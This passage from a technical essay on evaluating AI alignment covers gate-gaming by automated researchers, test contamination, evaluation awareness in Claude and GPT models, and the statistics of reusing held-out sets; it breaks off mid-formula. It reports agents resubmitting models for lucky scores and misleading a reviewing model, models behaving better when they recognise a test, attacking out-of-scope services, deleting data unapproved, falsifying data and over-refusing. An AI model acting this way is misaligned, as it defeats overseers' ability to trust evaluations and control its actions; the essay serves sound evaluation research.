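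Hill-climbing on the audit also required more checks. A model that produces gibberish scores well on safety because it says nothing harmful, so the researchers rejected models whose responses were too short or repetitive. They also rejected models that became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, showed more signs of recognising the audit, or refused more harmless requests.

Excessive refusal was again the main problem. On GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted version had an overall score of 21.6, while the best rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version was safer on nine of the ten behaviours but refused too often. Of the 73 versions that failed a gate, 69 failed the refusal gate.

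The judge rated the accepted winner's unnecessary refusals at 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly above the limit of 1.024. The winner still narrowly passed because the researchers rejected a version only if its whole confidence interval exceeded the limit. An agent that tries hundreds of versions will tend to find one that uses up whatever tolerance a gate allows. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring the final choice on a second set of harmless requests that the gate did not use.

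### Re-runs in hope of a lucky score

Chen and colleagues had a model read the records of all 1,601 methods for signs of cheating, and a second model confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. The others were generally attempts to get around the rules on training data or to mislead the model that reviewed the methods. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a winning method.

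These are only the cases that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most such attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but says that future models might not.

Even without deliberate re-runs, the best of about 150 honest attempts will score well partly by chance. This luck also affects the comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the people attempted. But the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, and the comparison used the same benchmarks that the agents had optimized against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of revision and the upward bias from taking the best score, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest.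 Auditing both the human methods and the agents' winners with Petri would have made the comparison more informative.

### Can benchmarks replace judgement?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments of an AI system's safety, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a good score on an honesty benchmark implies about how a model will behave once people rely on it.

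They give several reasons why agents might make this problem worse. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents can also produce far more research than people can check. And their results may share hidden weaknesses. If ten papers all find a model safe but rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

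Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is comparatively safe to automate, because they can test whether a method works with an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. They accept that their results may not extend to research without such a measure, and describe both benchmarks and audits as proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

The reply is convincing about scoring, since an agent can't talk an evaluator into giving a model a higher score on InjecAgent. But people still had to read roughly 25 questions and 25 responses and decide that InjecAgent tested the same mechanism as the other benchmarks. The single-benchmark experiment shows how much depended on that decision. The benchmarks also didn't determine how much weight to give the audits when the two gave conflicting results about deception.

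The worry about shared weaknesses also applies here, because the agents, the monitor that approved their code, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models. If these models all tend to miss some form of deception, the agents may not address it, the auditor may not test for it and the judge may not penalise it. Repeating the audits with another company's models would help check for this.

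## When the model knows or recognises the test

A held-out task can mislead developers even if they never meant to train on it. The task, or a discussion of it, may be in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Or the task may be new, but the model may recognise it as a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

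The table shows how the two problems might affect an assistant that divides a shared computing budget between its user and other people. The figures, which are invented, give the fraction of decisions in which the assistant leaves the others a fair share.

| Model | Published held-out tasks | New private tasks that look like tests | New private tasks that look like ordinary work | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
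| Before prosocial training | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Learned to share | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Met the published tasks in training | 85% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Shares when it recognises a test | 85% | 85% | 45% | 45% |

The three trained models are indistinguishable on the published tasks. If their scores on the training tasks also rose from 40 to 85 per cent, none of them would show a generalisation gap. Any new private task, even one that looks artificial, exposes the contaminated model, but detecting the model that recognises tests requires tasks that pass for ordinary work.

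### How test material reaches the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items can get into training data. Data collected from the web may include a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions and answers, and some developers deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. Deleting exact copies still leaves paraphrases and translations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports experiments showing that altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as clean training data from the same domain.

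Tests of cooperation are especially exposed to contamination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma are probably in the training data, and may influence models in ways that don't carry over to more complex settings. In honeypot tests, contamination can also cause evaluation awareness. A model that remembers that the situation is a test can pass without remembering an answer, because the harmless action is usually obvious. A leaked mathematics problem helps a model only if it remembers or can reconstruct the answer.

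A gain on a second benchmark doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the first one's test questions. In *Gaperon* (2025), researchers deliberately continued training their models on benchmark test questions. The benefit was smaller than they had expected, but scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points on CareQA.

Most leading developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have trouble detecting contamination. They can look for signs in the model, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a test item. But *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak in modern models, and that small changes in wording can change the result.

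An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In one setup the check flagged 11 problems, and Anthropic had to rerun them with the leaks blocked to learn how much the leaks had affected the score. The model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

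### Recognising a test that is new

A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never mention the possibility unprompted, and it may mention the possibility without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises recent research in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. In another study it describes, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

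*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations with several kinds of test, including a suite that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had used to study training against scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims). The researchers gave transcripts produced by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. It identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test transcripts and mistook 5.38 per cent of the real conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised most tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It identified private tests as easily as public ones, so familiarity with leaked material can't be the main explanation.

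Unprompted recognition was less common. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that the model was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs on such evaluations and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

A model might behave better in tests because it has overfitted to features that tests share, or because it pursues different aims when it expects scrutiny. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour within the evaluation cannot distinguish these causes. The distinction matters to a developer because more varied training should help with overfitting but may not help with a model that adapts to scrutiny.

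The reason a model suspects a test also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a model suspects a test whenever somebody asks it to make another AI less inclined to preserve itself, it will probably also suspect one when a real researcher asks, so the test may still predict its behaviour. But if it becomes suspicious because a simulated tool returns implausible results, it won't have that cue in real work and may behave differently there.

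### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its honeypots, and reports that the model refused or objected because it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from the company's automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6 per cent of the time without prompting, against 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. When AISI asked it to tell tests from real use, however, it did no better than earlier models, so training may have changed how readily it voiced a suspicion more than its ability to recognise a test. Similar comments also appeared during training, mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by AI agents. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that training on scenarios close to its tests was partly responsible for the model's evaluation awareness.

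Awareness of being tested seems to have influenced some results. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Apollo Research found unambiguous references to testing in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The model was at least sometimes more honest in runs where its reasoning showed high awareness. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

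Anthropic still considers the model generally safe, because many less obvious tests raised no suspicion and its behaviour in pilot use broadly agreed with the tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* adds that the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it could not have known it was being tested. These are good reasons to think some of the improvement was real. But engineers testing a coding assistant rarely give it an opportunity to blackmail anyone, so pilot use provides little evidence about the behaviour in which the honeypot scores improved most.

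Souly and colleagues found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, when allowed to reason, mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of their scenarios, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. When asked directly, however, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, comments on evaluation significantly more than earlier models. Its internal representations also largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

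### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after the model had finished training, so those tests could not have been in the training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below are for both models at their highest reasoning setting.

| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
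| Denied commands (built after training) | Retrying or bypassing a command that a safety reviewer has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings (built after training) | Looking for a way around a barrier such as denied access | 64% | 19% |
| Hacking honeypot | Attacking a service outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

In the honeypot test, OpenAI gives the model a very hard hacking problem and puts a second copy of the answer on a service that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI developed the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on the same kind of problem. OpenAI didn't add honeypots to training to target the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar temptation.

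Timing can rule out contamination by these tests, but not evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, and says evaluations where this occurs can be treated much like contaminated ones. Metagaming was far more common in the honeypot test than in simulated office work. Astra's was mostly about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot was built. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay by an outside critic, questions the honeypot result because of evaluation awareness, and argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's tests whether or not it was better aligned. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services don't establish that the model would respect every boundary.

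OpenAI's best attempt to tell better behaviour apart from recognition of the test used 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. Astra and Sol both continued each task from the same point, in a simulated copy of the workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a reduction of 53 per cent. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

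OpenAI then removed every task in which either model's reasoning had shown awareness. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so the awareness it expressed doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A rough calculation supports this. At Sol's overall rate, the roughly 5,200 tasks in which Astra expressed awareness would have produced about seven serious flags. Even if awareness had prevented all seven, that would explain only a small part of the difference of 39 flags. The calculation assumes that these tasks were about as risky as the rest, and neither method can account for recognition the model never expressed. The comparison also reflects every change between Sol and Astra, so it can't isolate the effect of any particular kind of training.

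Apollo Research was more cautious about its own tests. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

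Recognising a test may also make behaviour worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the test would overstate the danger. AISI warns against relying on this explanation, because other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

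### Keeping tasks out of the training data

Writing tasks after training ends is the most reliable protection against contamination, because nobody has to find and delete copies in the training data. The protection lasts for one generation of models, since a task that was new to Astra may be in its successor's training data, particularly if OpenAI publishes it. New tasks can also be close variants of old ones, in which case writing them after training gives little protection.

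Private tasks stay useful longer than public ones, provided nobody publishes them or describes them in detail. Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from recognising them as tests, as Williams and colleagues' results for OpenAI's private tests show. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks measure what their designers intended. An outside evaluator who runs private tasks through a developer's service has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

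A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on some of those files. The method only works if developers filter their data, and it misses indirect leaks, such as a blog post that paraphrases a task, because these are unlikely to include the string. A model's failure to reproduce the string is therefore weak evidence that its training data did not contain the benchmark's tasks.

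### Making tests resemble actual use

Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. On all three measures, evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time on the same categories.

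The forecasts were less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of the model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real technical environments, which developers may be able to fix.

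Rare temptations are a harder problem, because a million ordinary conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Tests of prosocial behaviour face the same difficulty, since most chatbot conversations offer no chance to break a promise or take more than a fair share. Developers would need to draw on uses where such choices arise, such as agents that negotiate or schedule shared equipment. Outside researchers also lack access to the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 63.9 per cent of the time.

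Another approach is to make invented situations more convincing. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, around the audit tool Petri. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked out the simulated transcript in only 62 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. But all the models they tested this way could still tell scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research from real use, because the request was unusual even though the tools were realistic.

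Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a simulator draft several next steps, then asked a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic. The simulator continued with the version that looked most like real use. They report that this compared favourably with using the same computing power to run more audits. A possible weakness is that the copy can only point out cues it can describe, so the method may remove the cues that prompt a model to write that it suspects a test but leave others in place.

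The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, instead of staging whole dilemmas. At least some of these properties seem easier to test without the model recognising the test. But someone then has to show that the properties predict how agents behave together.

### Measuring awareness beside behaviour

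Since no test is perfectly disguised, developers can record how often a model shows awareness of being tested and report this next to its behaviour. The usual method is to have another model search the transcripts for comments about testing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined how much this method misses. In each of six open models, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real conversations. But a judge saw no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses would contain a comment about testing.

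A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Internal patterns in the model are an imperfect sign of recognition too, because benchmark questions differ in style from casual conversations, and the patterns may reflect only that difference.

In an automated audit, the auditor can rewind a conversation after the model becomes suspicious and try again. The final version may therefore contain no suspicious comments only because the auditor discarded the versions that did. To account for this, Souly and colleagues report awareness separately for the final version, for any version, and averaged across all versions.

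Developers with access to a model's internals can suppress the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, then repeat the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic did this, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception, power seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Suppression gives more direct evidence than counting a model's comments about being tested, but strong interventions can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that some made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, so a change in behaviour after suppression may not be due to lost awareness.

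A simple count of comments about testing can change how a developer interprets a prosocial result. Suppose training raises a model's rate of fair sharing on held-out tasks from 40 to 70 per cent, and the proportion of runs with such comments from almost none to 40 per cent. If the trained model shares fairly in 95 per cent of the runs with comments and 53 per cent of the others, its gain in the runs without comments is about 13 points, compared with 30 overall. The runs with comments may involve more obvious moral choices, so the developer should compare both models on the same tasks, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol.

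## How many tasks are needed, and how often a held-out set can be used

A 13-point gain on held-out tasks could be due to chance if the developer used few tasks or tried many methods before reporting it. The developer can estimate both effects before running any test. The estimates are discouraging for only a few dozen social tasks.

### Tasks count for more than items

Suppose a held-out set for fair sharing has ten tasks, such as sharing a lake, a computing budget or a kitchen. Each task has 20 items that vary the names, numbers and wording. The set has 200 items but far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that mistakes the kitchen task for a competition will probably fail most of that task's 20 items.

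The within-task correlation *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if items from the same task are no more alike than items from different tasks, and 1 if all items in a task get the same score. With *m* items per task, the design effect is

$$
D = 1 + (m-1)\,r
$$

and *N* items carry as much information as *N*/*D* independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. If the model succeeds on a proportion *p* of the items, the standard error is

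$$
SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,D}{N}}
$$

The table assumes *r* = 0.3 and a success rate of 50 per cent.

| Held-out set | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks of 20 items | 6.7 | 30 | 9.2 points |
| 10 tasks of 200 items | 60.7 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 100 tasks of 2 items | 1.3 | 154 | 4.0 points |
| 200 tasks of 1 item | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

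Writing ten times as many items for the same ten tasks barely helps. With a correlation of 0.3 between items in the same task, ten tasks can never give more information than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent items. At the same correlation, the three core scenarios in Anthropic's honeypot suite would give at most as much information as ten independent items, even with 52,000 prompts.

A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an experiment on which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when a benchmark's designers generate questions from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, reports correlations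 near 0.9. Accounting for these correlations widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models were no longer distinguishable. Neither study is about cooperation, so a developer would have to estimate *r* for social tasks from a pilot.

The correlation also depends on what the developer compares. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but it was 31.5 for one pair whose difference came mostly from particular subjects. Prosocial training could easily produce this pattern if it helps in resource games but not in negotiations.

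Asking a judge model to rate the same answer again adds very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Planning for a gain of a given size

Running the trained and untrained models on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison than running them on different ones, because both models tend to find the same tasks hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions such a comparison needs:

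$$
n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}
$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the true difference between models *A* and *B* varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and *K* is the number of answers per question. The *z* terms set the error rates. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the squared bracket is about 7.85.

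In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the models' answers don't vary when a question is repeated, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 88. If the answers do vary, with σ² = 1/6 for each model, the 10-point figure rises to 349 with one answer per question, or 114 with ten. Repeating a task therefore helps when a model's answers vary, but it can't reduce the variation between tasks. The formula assumes independent questions, so if items are clustered within tasks, the relevant number is closer to the number of tasks than to the number of items.

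The generalisation gap is harder to measure than either the training gain or the held-out gain. If the two gains each have a standard error of 4 points and come from different tasks, the gap has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. A real gap would have to be about 16 points for the developer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Finding no significant gap with a small set is therefore weak evidence that training hasn't overfitted.

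Rare failures require a different calculation. If a model breaks promises in 1 per cent of situations, the chance of seeing no broken promise in *n* independent tests is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure for harmful responses. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which paraphrases of a few tempting situations would not be, however many there were.

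### The best of many methods

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. Suppose that 150 methods are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and that a developer scores each on 200 independent items. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all 150 scores are less than *z* standard errors above the truth is Φ(*z*)¹⁵⁰, where Φ(*z*) is the chance for a single score. The median of the best score is the point where this equals one half:

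$$
\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/150} \approx 0.9954, \qquad z \approx 2.60
$$

Multiplying 2.60 by the standard error of 3.5 points gives an inflation of about 9 points. The developer will therefore typically report a success rate of 59 per cent for a method whose true rate is 50 per cent, even if nobody deliberately resubmits a model in the hope of a lucky score. If the 200 items came from ten tasks with *r* = 0.3, the standard error would be 9.2 points and the inflation about 24 points.

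Real cases are usually less extreme. Similar methods tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so their chance errors are correlated, which reduces the inflation in the best score. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it. The methods may also differ in quality. If their true rates varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, equal to the standard error, the best-scoring method would score about 13 points above average, and about half of that lead would be real.

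In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the items used to select it, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and the tuning method. For prompts found by random search on law questions, the inflated scores correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases.

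These figures probably overstate the role of luck. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights. A prompt that scores 40 per cent gets only about 5 per cent more weight than one that scores 35 per cent, so some of the best prompt's lead over this average may be real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the reporting rule.

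A developer who wants a guarantee, rather than an estimate of the typical error, can use Hoeffding's inequality. For *k* methods fixed before anyone sees the results, each scored on *n* independent items,

$$
\Pr(\text{some score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}
$$

The factor *k* comes from adding up the chances that each method's score is wrong. Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

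$$
\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}
$$

With 200 items, the bound is 9.6 points for one method and 14.7 points for 150 methods. Because the number of methods, *k*, appears inside a logarithm, testing 15,000 would raise the bound only to about 18 points. Heavy use of a held-out set therefore looks fairly safe, but only if the developer chooses all the methods in advance.

### Why feedback breaks the bound

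Developers normally look at each score before deciding what to try next, so different scores would have led them to test different methods. A bound would therefore have to cover all the methods they might have tested, not only the 150 they did test, and the number of possible methods can grow exponentially with the number of attempts.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit such feedback. Suppose a held-out set has 200 questions, each with two possible answers. An entrant who knows nothing about the questions submits 150 lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the kept lists. These lists do slightly better than chance on the held-out questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The vote would score about 68 per cent on average, but the same method would score only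 50 per cent on new questions. This 18-point error exceeds the 14.7-point bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 150 methods fixed in advance.

Larger held-out sets can also be overfitted. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 possible clues, none of them related to the answer. The analyst kept the clues that seemed to work in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

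Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Their version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a method, and the program calculates its average score on the training and held-out sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the held-out score is close to it.
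3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out the exact held-out score by submitting slightly different methods. In the simulation, the program prevented the false 63 per cent. For prosocial training, the budget might run out quickly, because a model usually scores higher on the tasks it trained on. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from another source, so a developer could get it from a validation set and use the protected set to check it.

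The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for contests, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. If the best score so far is 60, the margin is 3 points and the next three attempts score 62, 59 and 66, the entrant sees 60, 60 and 66. With a margin of 5 points on a 100-point scale, the published score can rise only about 20 times, which limits how much anyone can learn from the scores. A version without a fixed margin requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the score differences on individual items.

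The mathematical guarantees for both methods are of little use for small held-out sets. For 150 attempts, a tolerance of 10 points, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million items. With 200 items and a 5-point margin, the Ladder's theorem allows errors of more than 70 points. Both theorems hold even for the worst possible analyst, and the methods did much better in simulations, but those simulations used 10,000 and 4,000 held-out items. A developer with 200 items can still use the Ladder's rule as a sensible precaution, but needs separate test tasks to measure the final gain.

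The Ladder also gives less protection if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Automated researchers that share their results pose the same problem, so a developer should apply the rule to the team's best score instead of each agent's.

### Image test sets that survived heavy reuse

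In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the original public test sets for years, so there was good reason to expect severe overfitting. Accuracy fell on the new images, which they attribute to the images being slightly harder. But each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new set. If later classifiers had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk.

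*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when classifiers are similar, because they make similar mistakes and testing another one reveals little new. It also discusses evidence that having many possible labels limits overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are unknowingly following something like the Ladder. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest, the rankings hardly changed because there had been little overfitting.

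These results are reassuring about ordinary research habits, but there are reasons to doubt that they carry over to a few dozen social tasks. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error at 50 per cent accuracy is half a percentage point, and the best of 150 equally good classifiers would gain only 1.3 points by luck. The corresponding gain for ten social tasks was 24 points. Many social tasks also offer only two actions, whereas ImageNet has a thousand labels. Automated researchers may also try more varied methods than people who build on one another's classifiers, so the methods' errors may have less in common. An earlier paper by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), left open whether its finding would hold for other tasks, such as language modelling.

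The drop in accuracy also shows that careful researchers can follow a documented procedure and still produce a harder test. Somebody who writes a new set of negotiation scenarios "in the same way" as the last one should expect at least as much variation in difficulty, which is a further reason to run the untrained model on both sets.

### Choosing a method for unfamiliar kinds of task

A method that does best on new fishing games may not be the best for negotiations. Researchers on domain generalisation study a similar problem, in which a classifier trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, and then has to deal with a kind it has never seen. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three ways to choose the settings for training:

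- **Validation within the training domains.** The developer sets aside some examples from each domain and chooses the settings that do best on them.
- **Leaving out one domain at a time.** With five domains, the developer trains five models for each choice of settings, leaving a different domain out each time, and averages their scores on the domains left out. The developer then retrains on all five with the best settings.
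- **Validation on the test domain.** The developer uses examples from the very domain that is supposed to be unfamiliar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, and limit it to 20 queries per method, with no choosing among checkpoints.

The choice of data for selecting settings can matter more than the training method. Colored MNIST, for example, is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the reported gains on it disappeared when researchers stopped using the test domain to choose settings, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). A prosocial model that responds to the word "cooperate" is relying on a similar clue.

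Validating on whole domains left out of training comes closest to testing what a developer wants to know, but it takes many experiments. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) counts 61 for five image datasets, and says that researchers rarely report this kind of selection because it takes so many. It also doesn't reliably choose better settings. On DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, ordinary training scored 41.2 per cent with validation inside the training domains and 40.6 per cent with domains left out. A method called MMD scored 39.4 and 23.4 per cent, with an uncertainty of 9.4 points on the second score.

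The small number of domains may be part of the reason. Five domains give only five observations of how well a method transfers, however many images each contains, so one unusual domain can decide the choice. The clinical paper uses a procedure that requires less computation, reserving one domain for validation and another for testing. In some of its experiments, the misleading clue is intermediate in strength in the validation domain, between its strength in the training data and in the test domain. A developer could similarly reserve promise-keeping for validation and negotiation for testing, but each would cover only one new domain.

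### Rejecting a model versus training on the test

Choosing between models by a test puts pressure on the test, as training on it does. It might therefore seem to be just a slower way of teaching models to pass. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post by Matt MacDermott, argues that the two are different in kind. Suppose that only 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model (one that has the intended values), and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen idea, discards it if it fails, and tries another until one passes. By Bayes' rule,

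$$
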